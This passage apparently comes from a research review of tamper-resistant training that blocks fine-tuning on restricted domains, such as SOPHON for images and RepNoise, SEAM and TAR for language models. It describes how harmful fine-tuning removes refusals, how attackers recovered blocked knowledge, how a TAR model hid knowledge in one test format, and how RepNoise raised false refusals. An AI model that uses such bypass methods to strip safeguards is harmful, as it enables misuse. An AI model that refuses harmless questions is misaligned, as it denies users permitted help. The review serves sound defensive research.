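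Henderson and colleagues tested only one permitted use, recognising professions. The protected model learned this from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny, but its training had included the task. The result shows that a defender can block one task and preserve another on the same texts when both are known in advance. They leave open whether the model can still learn other tasks, such as recognising a person's field of study.

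### CIFAR-10 cut in half

Deng and colleagues started with a 54-million-parameter image network that had learned the ten classes of Imagenette, and blocked fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. They gave half of the training images to the defender and half to the attacker, as they did for every dataset they blocked. The table shows the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes of fine-tuning, and on Imagenette before fine-tuning.

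| Starting network | All weights, old last layer | All weights, new last layer | New last layer only | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 85.1 | 44.5 | 99.6 |
| NTL | 84.4 | 86.7 | 56.2 | 90.2 |
| SOPHON | 15.2 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 96.2 |

A network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, so a misuser would do far better starting from random weights than from the SOPHON network. NTL gave no lasting protection, and it even helped the attacker who trained only a new last layer. NTL's training had included labelled CIFAR-10 images, and learning to misclassify them may have taught the network features that distinguish the classes.

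The number of training steps doesn't quite match the description of the split. Deng and colleagues count 250 steps of 200 images as one pass. That is 50,000 images, the size of the full CIFAR-10 training set. Either the attacker in this test also had the defender's images, or one "pass" went through the attacker's half twice. Either way, the test measures accuracy on unseen images, but from the same collection.

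SOPHON also held on four other collections when Deng and colleagues blocked each in turn:

| Blocked and attacked collection | Trained from scratch | Ordinary network, fine-tuned | SOPHON network, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC (objects) | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% |
| STL (objects) | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| MNIST (digits) | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| SVHN (digits) | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% |

The 19.6% accuracy on SVHN is the share of ones in its test set, so the network was apparently labeling every picture "one". This means the result is not a partial leak. Fine-tuning did not help, as accuracy was exactly the same after one pass and after twenty in all five repetitions.

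### Blocked knowledge that remains in the weights

As with EncoderLock, a network that gives a constant answer may still have the features it needs, and the tests with other optimisers suggest that this one does. In most tests, the attacker used one step size for all weights. With Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, the protected network reached 22.2%, 56.4% and 50.2% on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes.

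Deng and colleagues then continued training for another 30 passes. Accuracy rose to 78.8% with Adadelta and 75.6% with Adam, compared with about 64% for training from scratch with either optimizer. With Adagrad, accuracy averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs must have recovered while others did not. They point out that the attacker needed about ten times as many passes as training from scratch. But by their definition, doing better than training from scratch is a partial success for the attacker, and it suggests that the weights still contained useful knowledge from pre-training.

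Recovery required longer training, not a method that the defender had overlooked, since the simulated attacks also used Adam. The 50 simulated steps amount to a fifth of one pass, and the protection held for at least ten passes before accuracy began to rise. This fits the analysis by Zheng and colleagues, in which a defence can slow training without removing information.

In the tests with the two lowest learning rates, the protected network's accuracy stayed between 0.9% and 1.4% throughout fine-tuning. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in its ten classes, so a network whose answers didn't depend on the picture would score 10%. A score of 1% means that the network's output depends on the picture in a way that makes the right answer less likely. An attacker might therefore get useful information from the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. MLAC's correction guards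 against this kind of leak when there are two classes, but SOPHON has no equivalent, and Deng and colleagues did not try the attack.

### The missing test: fine-tuning on another collection

Deng and colleagues tested seven restricted domains: the five collections above and two collections of faces for the image generator. In each test, they blocked one collection and then fine-tuned on that same one. They did not, for example, block CIFAR-10 and fine-tune on CINIC or STL, which have the same or nearly the same classes.

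This test would have needed no new protected networks, because one already existed for each of the five collections. Fine-tuning each network on the other four collections would have given twenty more results. Eight of these pair collections of the same kind, such as CIFAR-10 and STL or MNIST and SVHN, and low accuracy would show that the block extends to other collections of that kind. The other twelve pair objects with digits, and low accuracy there would be false triggering if the developer wanted to block only one kind.

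Both kinds of result are necessary, because SOPHON's training preserves accuracy on Imagenette but does nothing to keep the network trainable for other tasks. A network that is stuck on one answer for CIFAR-10 might also be stuck for digits, X-rays or aerial photos of tractors. It would then easily pass the test on STL, but only because nobody could fine-tune it for anything. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* aims for this general resistance in language models, but SOPHON is meant to block only chosen domains.

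CINIC contains the CIFAR-10 images as well as shrunken ImageNet images, so when it is used as a held-out test, the attacker should have only the ImageNet images. Training on these may also be harder to block, because SOPHON has to preserve the features that work on Imagenette, which also comes from ImageNet.

In the summary published with the SOPHON paper, the reviewers list generalization to "untested/unseen domains" as unclear. Work on language models gives reason to doubt it, because the defence in *Representation Noising* (2024) failed when the defender had no samples from the attack's domain.

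### Two losses and what they block

SOPHON has two losses for making the simulated attacks on classifiers fail, and each implies a different definition of the blocked domain. Reversing the sign of ordinary cross-entropy works poorly because its gradient grows as the network's answers get worse. Training then tends to diverge, and Deng and colleagues saw the loss jump suddenly or stop being a valid number.

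The inverse cross-entropy loss (ICE) uses the labels. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the loss for one picture is

ICE = −log(1 − p)

It is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.01, and its gradient goes to zero with p, so training settles down. The other loss, KLU, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from uniform. With C classes and probabilities p₁ to p_C, it is

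KLU = −(1/C) · Σ log(C · p_j)

This is zero when every class has probability 1/C, whatever the correct answer is.

The ICE loss blocks a task, such as recognising race from faces, so false triggering would affect permitted questions about the same faces, such as gender. The KLU loss blocks a whole theme, such as faces. Every question about faces then fails by design, and false triggering would affect permitted pictures that resemble faces, such as portraits of statues or dolls.

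Deng and colleagues argue for this distinction but do not test it, and there are reasons to doubt both parts of it. ICE does not protect gender classification if the source domain is unrelated to faces, so gender classification may get worse when the network loses features that both tasks use. KLU may also block less than they expect. A network with five outputs for race satisfies the KLU loss as soon as those five probabilities are equal. Its features may still distinguish men from women, and a new last layer with two outputs could use them. The KLU loss can be computed without labels, but the simulated attacker still needs them to fine-tune a classifier, so the protection depends on which task the labels are for.

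Zheng, Yang and Yeh (2024) come closer to testing the distinction in *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes*. They used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces labelled for 40 attributes, and selected 12, including baldness, hair colour and glasses. Their method also simulates fine-tuning. It raises the loss on one restricted attribute and explicitly protects the eleven permitted attributes by lowering the loss on them.

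In one example, the model's score for ranking bald people above others fell from 77% to 63% (50% is chance), while its scores for hats and glasses fell by at most two points. The method could not separate attributes that are more alike. Blocking "blond hair" also damaged "brown hair", and similar links appeared between "grey hair" and "bald" and between "no beard" and "young".

Zheng, Yang and Yeh divide the loss on the restricted attribute by the loss on the permitted ones. The ratio averaged 8.0, but it ranged from 31.6 for "pale skin" to 0.08 for "grey hair", where the permitted attributes lost about twelve times as much as the restricted one. So blocking one question about a picture can spare other questions, but it may fail to spare closely related ones even when the defender has labels for all of them. A SOPHON model trained with ICE would protect the permitted questions less, because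 its training loss has no term for them.

### Other tests on image classifiers

Zheng, Yang and Yeh also blocked groups of related classes in ImageNet and CIFAR-100. They measured the effect on permitted classes, which Deng and colleagues did not. In one test, accuracy on devices fell from 92% to 66%, while accuracy on birds and dogs fell by no more than three points. This block is much weaker than SOPHON's, but there is evidence that the model remains usable for other things.

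The defender in these experiments knew the restricted classes. When the starting model was CLIP, which links pictures to text, the defender and the attacker each had five pictures per class from the same training set. Giving the attacker four times as many pictures weakened the protection. For one group of ImageNet classes, the loss on restricted classes fell from 9.9 to 2.8 times the loss on permitted classes.

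Their ImageNet groups would also allow a held-out test. Each group contains 38 classes, so a defender could train against 19 of them and let the attacker fine-tune on the rest. This would show whether a block on some kinds of device extends to others. Similarly, for the vehicle classifier, the defender could train against tanks and armoured cars, and the attacker could then fine-tune for rocket launchers.

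In their 2025 experiments on slowing down training, Zheng and colleagues also used the same dataset for defender and attacker. They trained networks to resist Stanford Cars, a collection of car pictures, and then fitted a new last layer to Stanford Cars. The protected networks learned it more slowly than the alternatives. Accuracy on ImageNet, the source domain, fell from 68.2% to 62.4% for ResNet-18 but rose from 81.8% to 82.8% for a vision transformer. They did not fine-tune either network on a different collection of car pictures or on pictures of something permitted, such as lorries.

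### Image generators

SOPHON's image generator is a diffusion model, which learns by predicting the random noise added to a picture. To block a domain, SOPHON trains the simulated copies to predict zero noise. It started from a model for CIFAR-100 and blocked the faces in CelebA. The protected model's squared error on faces was 0.99, about what a prediction of zero would give. After 20 passes of fine-tuning, the error was still 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The error on CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.478 to 0.500.

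SOPHON also blocked FFHQ, a collection of more varied faces, in a separate experiment. Fine-tuning the CelebA-protected model on FFHQ would have tested whether it resists training on new faces or only on the kind of photograph in CelebA.

Later work on Stable Diffusion has often kept the split design. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) blocked 26 objects, ten art styles and pornography, and for each they divided one set of pictures between the defender and the attacker. This is fairly realistic for an object such as a particular toy tortoise, since anyone who wants pictures of that toy will have photographs of the same thing. It is less realistic for pornography, where the two sides split 40 pictures from a single dataset. For the art styles, Abdalla and colleagues generated the pictures from prompts, whereas a real misuser would probably use scans of an artist's work.

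GIFT worsens the model's predictions on the blocked pictures and turns its internal features for them into noise, while preserving its performance on safe pictures. When the attacker tried to restore Van Gogh's style, a model protected only by erasing the style recovered it within 100 training steps. GIFT prevented this for about 600 steps. After that, the model produced pictures much like the attacker's training examples but could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat.

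An earlier method, IMMA, blocked more strongly. In the style tests, the model still produced pure noise after fine-tuning. But Abdalla and colleagues found that IMMA also made the model much worse at drawing safe concepts, while GIFT kept it close to the original. They regard GIFT's weaker block as a tradeoff for keeping the model useful, including for harmless fine-tuning.

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes a partly held-out test. The defender uses pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, and the attacker uses pictures from FLUX.1, a different image generator. The two sets can differ in style and composition, but both are synthetic and the defender still knows the theme. Gao and colleagues also prepared an attack set from harmless prompts, because fine-tuning on unrelated pictures can bring back an unlearned concept. A defender who considers only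 how closely the proxy matches the blocked theme would miss this attack.

Their method links the blocked concept to related harmless ones. Suppose the developer wants to block nudity but keep the model's ability to draw skin. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the blocked pictures and r the gradient on the harmless ones. A small fine-tuning step of size τ on the blocked pictures changes the two losses as follows:

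- The loss on the blocked pictures falls by about τ‖g‖².
- The loss on the harmless pictures changes by about −τ g·r.

The defender makes ‖g‖ small, so that the attacker learns slowly, and makes g·r negative, so that every step towards nudity damages the model's ability to draw skin. Gao and colleagues intend this damage because the attacker needs related abilities like this one. The model should keep these abilities as long as nobody fine-tunes it.

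The effect depends on which direction the attacker's data moves the weights. If FLUX.1 pictures give a gradient similar to g, the harmless abilities deteriorate as planned. If a misuser's photographs give a different gradient, the model may learn from them without that damage. A permitted user who fine-tunes the model on medical pictures of skin or on classical sculpture may move the weights in much the same direction as the attacker, and would then accidentally lose the abilities that made the model worth adapting.

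## RepNoise and SEAM: harmful question sets as proxies for language models

The image experiments blocked clearly defined things, such as a collection of digits or a particular toy tortoise. A developer who releases a language model usually wants to block "harmful" text. Such text can be about theft, self-harm, terrorism or malware, and it can be an answer, a story, a forum post or a computer program. No dataset covers all of this, so the attacker's data may differ from the defender's proxy in many more ways than one set of tank pictures differs from another.

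The attacker also has less to teach a chat model than an image classifier. The classifier has to learn to sort military vehicles, but a chat model such as Llama 2 has already been trained on text about most subjects, and later training only taught it to refuse some questions. Fine-tuning on a few harmful questions with compliant answers can remove the refusals. The defender has to make the refusals hard to remove while still letting other people fine-tune the model for their own work.

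### One question set for all harm

The usual proxy is BeaverTails, a public set of 333,963 question-answer pairs that crowdworkers labelled safe or unsafe. The unsafe pairs fall into 14 categories, such as animal abuse, hate speech and violent crime. *Representation Noising*, the paper by Domenic Rosati and colleagues that introduced the RepNoise defence, reports that the questions are based on an earlier collection of prompts and that one small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the harmful answers. BeaverTails therefore covers many topics but only one format, one family of questions and one model's style of answering.

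The four defences discussed here train on between 4,000 and 10,000 harmful pairs from this set. With 4,000 pairs, each category has fewer than 300 on average, though a category can be as broad as terrorism.

Researchers often use BeaverTails for testing as well. Rosati and colleagues took their main attack data and test questions from it and scored the answers with a classifier trained on its labels. They checked this classifier against GPT-4 on answers to 300 questions, all from BeaverTails, and found a rank correlation of 0.77, which is reasonable agreement.

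### RepNoise

For each harmful question, RepNoise needs two answers: a harmful one from BeaverTails and a refusal, which Llama 2 wrote. Training minimises

L = L(refusal) + b · L(noise) − a · log L(harmful)

L(refusal) is the ordinary prediction loss on the refusals, and L(harmful) is the same loss on the harmful answers, averaged over the network's layers. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, and the logarithm keeps this term from dominating. L(noise) is the MMD between the network's internal activations for harmful answers and random numbers from a normal distribution. The paper's algorithm gives the weights as a = 1 and b = 0.001, but its main formula swaps them.

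RepNoise lowers the MMD between blocked features and noise, whereas NTL raises the MMD between blocked and source features. If the activations were equally random whatever the text, they would carry no information about it for an attacker's fine-tuning to use. The noise and harmful terms exclude the question, which the harmful answer and the refusal share, so that the model can still understand what it is refusing.

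However, a low MMD does not prove that the information is gone, because it compares a whole batch of activations with noise, and a batch can look random overall while each text still produces a distinct pattern. Rosati and colleagues tested for remaining information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to tell harmful text from harmless text. With the published settings, the probe was on average only 0.003 less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original. RepNoise may therefore make harmful answers slow to relearn without erasing much information, as EncoderLock and SOPHON may do with images.

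RepNoise also depends on the model's existing refusals. On a version of Llama 2 without safety training, it reduced harmful answers at first, but stronger fine-tuning removed most of the protection.

### New topics and new sources

The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1, and the chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.05 before any attack. In the main experiment, the attacker fine-tuned on exactly the same samples that the defender had used, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge is the best case for the defence. This is even easier than a same-distribution test. They then made the attacker's data progressively less familiar:

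| Defender's data | Attacker's data | Score without defence | Score with RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | The same samples | 0.47–0.74 | 0.08–0.13 |
| 5,000 BeaverTails samples | 5,000 other BeaverTails samples | 0.35–0.76 | 0.08–0.12 |
| BeaverTails without certain categories | The missing categories | 0.40–0.81 | 0.00–0.14 |
| BeaverTails | HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions | – | 0.74 |
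| BeaverTails and 230 HEX-PHI samples | 100 other HEX-PHI samples | – | 0.01 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic continuations of text | 0.40–0.74 | 0.63–0.68 |
| Toxic continuations of text | BeaverTails | 0.47–0.74 | 0.05–0.64 |

The ranges cover fine-tuning runs of different strengths. A separate toxicity classifier scored the toxic continuations, so those figures are not quite on the same scale as the others.

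For the left-out-category test in the third row, Rosati and colleagues withheld five categories (crime, privacy, toxic language, violence and sexually explicit material) from the defence data, then fine-tuned on 1,000 samples from each. RepNoise resisted the fine-tuning almost as well as when the defence data included every category. The paper doesn't make clear whether they withheld the five together or one at a time. If it was one at a time, the defence data without "violence" still included "crime", which presumably contains many similar questions.

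Rosati and colleagues call these attacks "in-distribution" because the missing categories still come from BeaverTails, and in their abstract they claim protection against unseen kinds of harm only for in-distribution attacks. The questions come from the same source and the same model wrote the answers, so only the topic is new.

HEX-PHI tests the opposite case, with mostly familiar topics but questions from another source and in a different format. It has 330 questions in 11 categories, some of which, such as malware, are not in BeaverTails. The answers were close in style to those in BeaverTails, because Rosati and colleagues generated them with a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned on that dataset. After fine-tuning on 100 HEX-PHI samples, the protected model scored 0.74, about as high as an unprotected model in the other tests. The same procedure with 100 BeaverTails samples gave 0.06. The protection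 had survived a change of topic, but it failed here after a modest change in the questions.

Adding 230 HEX-PHI samples to the defence brought the score down to 0.01. This suggests that a defender can extend the block with a few hundred examples of the new kind. But this extra training used a learning rate fifteen times higher than before, and the paper does not report whether the model remained useful afterwards.

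The change from questions to toxic continuations was larger, and training on BeaverTails gave little or no protection against it. Under the mildest fine-tuning, the defended model was more toxic than the undefended one (0.63 versus 0.40). Training on toxic continuations protected better against harmful questions, but this protection disappeared as the fine-tuning became stronger. Rosati and colleagues write in their appendix that they do not consider this a major limitation, since neural networks commonly do badly outside their training domain. They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they write that defenders are unlikely to have data that overlaps much with the attacker's, which limits the method's effectiveness.

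The good results also depend on the number of defence samples and the random seed. With 1,000 defence samples instead of 10,000, scores after fine-tuning rose to between 0.28 and 0.73. With a different random seed, the same defence had a score of 0.75 after the strongest fine-tuning in the main experiment. The results for left-out categories come from a single seed, so another run might give much worse results.

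### SEAM's opposing gradients

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) divides defences of this kind into two groups. "Anchoring" methods such as RepNoise try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. "Self-destruction" methods let the model learn it but make the learning ruin its general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces a self-destruction method called SEAM, which takes the idea of a self-destructing model from MLAC.

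Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful question-answer pairs and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. SEAM minimises

L = −log L(harmful) + α · L(refusal) + β · cos(g_a, g_b), where cos(g_a, g_b) = g_a · g_b / (‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖)

The first two terms resemble those in RepNoise. The third is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which falls to −1 when they point in opposite directions. The weights are α = 1 and β = 0.01.

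When the cosine is negative, each small step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary instructions. Gao and colleagues' defence for image generators works on the same principle, but SEAM damages general ability instead of abilities related to the blocked concept. Conversely, a small step on ordinary instructions raises the loss on harmful answers, so legitimate fine-tuning should not make the model more harmful.

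Minimising the cosine requires second derivatives of the loss, which SOPHON ignores but SEAM estimates. SEAM computes each gradient at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones, then divides the difference by the size of the shift.

The cosine term trains against the proxy's gradient, g_a, but the attacker's data has its own gradient, g_x. Suppose SEAM has turned g_a 150° away from g_b, the gradient for general ability, and g_x lies at an angle φ from g_a. The angle between g_x and g_b is then at least 150° − φ. An attack step damages general ability when this angle is more than 90°, which is guaranteed only if φ is below 60°. Unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart, so φ can be expected to fall below 60° only if the proxy and the attacker's data are substantially similar. This argument holds only for a small first step.

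Wang and colleagues assume this similarity by giving the defender a harmful dataset "similar to" the attacker's. Their plots compare gradients from BeaverTails only with those from ordinary instructions, not with those from a second harmful dataset, so the angle φ for a realistic attacker is unknown. The same geometry applies to permitted data, so a poison-information service will damage its own model if it fine-tunes on its callers' questions and the resulting gradient is within 60° of g_a.

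### Seven categories against the other seven

For the main test, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on 4,000 BeaverTails samples, each paired with a refusal from GPT-4o, and on 4,000 samples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The attacker used other BeaverTails samples, 1,000 by default, so the harmful data for the defense and the attack came from the same distribution.

They also tested left-out categories, giving the defender seven BeaverTails categories and the attacker the other seven. Each cell below shows the harmfulness score in per cent, followed by general ability, measured as average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks (about 51% before fine-tuning).

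| Strength of fine-tuning | Undefended model, left-out test | SEAM, same distribution | SEAM, left-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 27.1 / 51.9 | 2.6 / 47.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| 2 | 78.5 / 50.2 | 3.1 / 42.7 | 1.5 / 47.7 |
| 3 | 79.2 / 49.1 | 5.5 / 39.3 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| 4 | 79.6 / 48.8 | 0.2 / 25.8 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

The undefended model became harmful and kept its general ability. The model defended with SEAM gave almost no harmful answers in either test, and under the strongest fine-tuning it lost so much ability that it produced strings of disconnected words. The same-distribution figures are averages of twenty runs with different seeds, and the runs varied little, so SEAM seems much more stable than RepNoise. SEAM also had the lowest harmfulness in a comparison with several earlier defences, including RepNoise and TAR.

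Wang and colleagues conclude that SEAM remains effective in "previously unseen domains", but the mildest left-out test is an exception by their own standard. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%, and the model in that test scored 11.7% and 49.7%. An attacker would gain little from it, since it still answered most harmful questions safely, but neither part of the defence had fully worked. Two Llama 3 models also counted as compromised in same-distribution tests, with harmfulness of 12.6% and 17.5%.

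SEAM's left-out test has the same limitation as RepNoise's. All harmful fine-tuning data in the SEAM paper comes from BeaverTails, so both halves have questions from the same source and answers by the same author. RepNoise passed this kind of test and then failed on HEX-PHI. SEAM might do better because the damage it causes depends on the direction of the attacker's updates rather than on hiding particular text. Testing SEAM on HEX-PHI would show whether it does.

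Wang and colleagues replaced Alpaca, the benign dataset of everyday instructions, with MathQA, a set of maths problems. Harmfulness stayed below 10%, and general ability still collapsed under strong fine-tuning. The two datasets are very different, so the choice of benign data matters less than one might expect. They did not try replacing the harmful data.

### The assumptions behind SDD and CTRAP

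Two other self-destruction methods from 2025 use BeaverTails in the same way. One of them, *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), pairs 8,000 of its harmful questions, spread evenly over the 14 categories, with good answers to unrelated questions. A request for help with cyberbullying, for example, gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. An attacker who trains the model to comply with harmful requests has to make these answers less likely. Chen and colleagues argue that this also makes the model worse at giving good answers in general.

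The measurements support that conclusion, which needed testing because a model could stop giving biographies in reply to harmful questions and still give them on request. After harmful fine-tuning, the protected chat model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 47.0% to 29.3% (guessing gives 25%). The paper gives no figure for an undefended model after the same fine-tuning, but the undefended models in the SEAM tests lost little ability.

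Unlike SEAM, SDD was tested with attack data from another dataset. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 100 samples from AdvBench and measured the share of answers that received the highest harm rating. For the chat version of Llama 2, the share rose to 50% to 80% without SDD and stayed at 0% with it. For a version without chat training, the share was 43% to 57% without SDD and 15% to 21% with it.

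These tests may have been very small. The protected chat model's average ratings (2.14, 2.57 and 1.57) are all rounded multiples of one seventh, which suggests seven questions or a multiple of seven. A model that gave the worst kind of answer to a fifth of all questions would still score 0% on seven questions about one time in five. The figures for the version without chat training fit a test of 33 questions. The result is promising, but the 0% scores are weaker evidence than they appear.

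The held-out tests for SEAM and SDD don't cover data that is new in both topic and source, which a misuser may bring, such as a collection of malware code. SEAM's test uses new topics from the same source as the defender's training data. SDD's test uses a new source, but the defender can train on all 14 categories.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, think that removing selected knowledge cannot work, because a capable model quickly learns the harmful task again from the attacker's examples. They therefore plant a "collapse trap" by minimising

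L(alignment) + λ · L(collapse), where L(collapse) is measured at the weights θ − α∇L(harmful)

The shifted weights are those the model would have after one step of harmful fine-tuning. L(collapse) is low if the model with these weights answers everything with a fixed word, such as "error". The released model has not taken the step, so it should behave normally. The trap, like the cosine term in SEAM, works in the direction of the proxy's gradient.

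The defender in CTRAP uses 5,000 harmful samples based on BeaverTails. Yi and colleagues state that the attacker uses different samples from the same distribution. Averaged over three models and several attacks, 4.0% of answers were harmful with CTRAP, compared with 23.1% with RepNoise and 25.1% without a defence. In this comparison, RepNoise gave little protection even when the attacker's data came from the same distribution as the defender's.

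Zloczower and colleagues later tested six defences, including CTRAP and SDD, on four models and found that in most cases the resistance wore off as harmful fine-tuning continued. Their harmful data also came from BeaverTails, so the tests measure how long the protection lasts but not whether it extends to harmful data from other sources.

### Legitimate fine-tuning

A self-destructing model is useful only if it survives ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned SEAM and undefended models on four standard tasks and on exam questions from three areas of MMLU:

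| Legitimate task | Undefended model | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| SST2: whether a film review is positive | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| AGNEWS: the topic of a news article | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| GSM8K: school maths problems | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| AlpacaEval: general instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |
| Exams in maths and logic | 44.7% | 43.3% |
| Exams in medicine and psychology | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Exams in law and politics | 52.8% | 53.5% |

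SEAM did about as well as the undefended model on all of them. But the first three tasks have almost nothing in common with harmful questions, and AlpacaEval resembles the everyday instructions in SEAM's training. The exams are closer in subject, since they include clinical knowledge and security studies, but still very different in form, because the model only has to choose among given answers. The other papers also use tasks that are far from harmful questions. CTRAP uses SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K, and SDD uses a collection of general chats. RepNoise models learned to turn descriptions of video games, restaurants and weather into structured data as well as the original model did.

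Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned SEAM on data much closer to the blocked material, using 2,000 OR-Bench prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, with answers from GPT-5-mini. The model's general ability score rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. In another test, it wrongly refused 8% of safe questions, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones.

This is good evidence against false triggering, but the experiment used LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Even when the attacker used LoRA on harmful data, SEAM's general ability fell only to between 43.6% and 48.6%, far from a collapse. A test with LoRA therefore could not have revealed much damage, and full fine-tuning on the same prompts might have a larger effect.

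Legitimate datasets can also contain some harmful text, as a moderation firm's would. When a fifth of the fine-tuning samples came from BeaverTails and the rest from Alpaca, SEAM's general ability score stayed at 50.8%, so a few harmful examples are unlikely to ruin the model.

RepNoise causes more problems before any fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues asked the original model and the RepNoise model safe questions that look dangerous, such as what a bomb is. The original model fully answered 88% of them, and the RepNoise model answered 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, in which the model answered but also objected. This 17-point drop on harmless questions is a clear case of false triggering, though the researchers call the increase in refusals small.

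Legitimate fine-tuning can also weaken the protection. After training on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, the RepNoise model's harmfulness rose from 1.16 to 2.13 on a five-point scale. The undefended model's rose slightly less, from 1.02 to 1.68. The RepNoise model was still far from fully harmful.

None of these experiments shows what would happen to the poison-information service, whose callers need detailed answers about the same substances a poisoner would ask about. BeaverTails could be used to test this partly, because crowdworkers labelled many of its answers safe. Full fine-tuning of a SEAM model on those question-answer pairs would keep the familiar style of question but leave out the harmful answers. If the model collapsed, the cause would be the style of BeaverTails and not harm.

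## TAR: proxy texts on weapons and damage to nearby subjects

The defences built on BeaverTails are meant to stop a language model from answering harmful requests. Removing dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer security is harder, because students and researchers in those fields need much of the same knowledge. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method meant to keep the dangerous knowledge out of reach even after fine-tuning.

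### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

A public test that asked directly how to build a weapon and listed the right answers would help attackers, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote questions about related knowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark*. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and Zhu and colleagues tested their synthetic textbooks on it. The original paper describes 4,157 four-option questions, while the TAR experiments use a version with 3,668.

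Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of danger. The lowest is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do. The middle level contains expert topics such as advanced virology or software reverse engineering, and the highest contains actual weapons knowledge. WMDP tests the middle level, which includes precursors, neighbours and components of weapons knowledge. The idea is that a model without the middle level will also lack the highest but should keep the lowest.

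A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Li and colleagues checked this stand-in with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after training to forget the subject. This supports the use of WMDP, although the private questions were written through the same process as the public ones and differed only in how dangerous they were.

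A low score can also have other causes. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released. The model scored about 25%, chance level, on the biology questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right. The model still had much of the knowledge but did not show it in the standard test.

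### Cell biology in place of bioweapons

TAR also needs proxy texts to train against. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues took passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, and used a language model to label each one as cellular biology or not. The 7,558 passages on cellular biology went into the proxy dataset, and the other 42,426 went into the data on which the model should keep working. The proxy dataset also includes 54,258 short samples from Camel AI Biology, a general dataset.

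For computer security, TAR used about 18,000 write-ups from capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve hacking puzzles and then explain their solutions. For chemistry, it used a private collection of hazardous texts.

The biology proxy therefore consists largely of ordinary science. The choice of data builds in some false triggering before any training, because the material to be blocked includes what a cell biology student studies and the contest write-ups that a security trainee learns from.

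The proxy texts differ from the WMDP questions in subject and format, so a low WMDP score after training is evidence that the block extends beyond the proxy texts. But if a block on cell biology extends to expert questions about pathogens, it may well also extend to the ordinary virology between those subjects. The 42,426 other biology passages should limit this damage, but only for subjects they represent well.

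### Training and the cost in general knowledge

TAR starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and has two stages. The first trains the model to respond to proxy text with random internal activations. The second simulates fine-tuning, as MLAC and SOPHON do, with attacks of 64 steps in each of 750 rounds. It minimises

L = λ · L(blocked) + L(kept)

L(blocked) is the negative entropy of the model's predictions on proxy text, averaged over the simulated attacks. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next word the same probability, so this term favors a model whose predictions are still close to uniform after an attack. L(kept) combines the ordinary prediction loss on permitted text with a penalty for changes in the model's activations on that text. The weight λ is 4 for biology and computer security and 3 for chemistry.

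Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy because raising the attacker's prediction loss, as MLAC does, disrupted only the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the loss fell again. With entropy, the attack eventually failed at every step.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other fields.

| Blocked field | General questions, before → after protection | Hazardous questions, before → after protection | Hazardous questions after attacks |
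|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 → 54.7 | 70.5 → 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 → 56.5 | 47.8 → 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Computer security | 68.2 → 60.7 | 46.4 → 23.6 | 28.6 |

Ordinary unlearning preserved more of the model's general knowledge, but the attacks reversed it. With one such method, RMU, the model scored 65.8% on general questions and 31.2% on hazardous biology, but fine-tuning raised the biology score to 64.9%. With a version of MLAC adapted to language models, the model scored 49.1% on general questions, and its biology score still recovered to 50.6%. An adapted SOPHON reduced general accuracy to 27.2%, which made the model useless.

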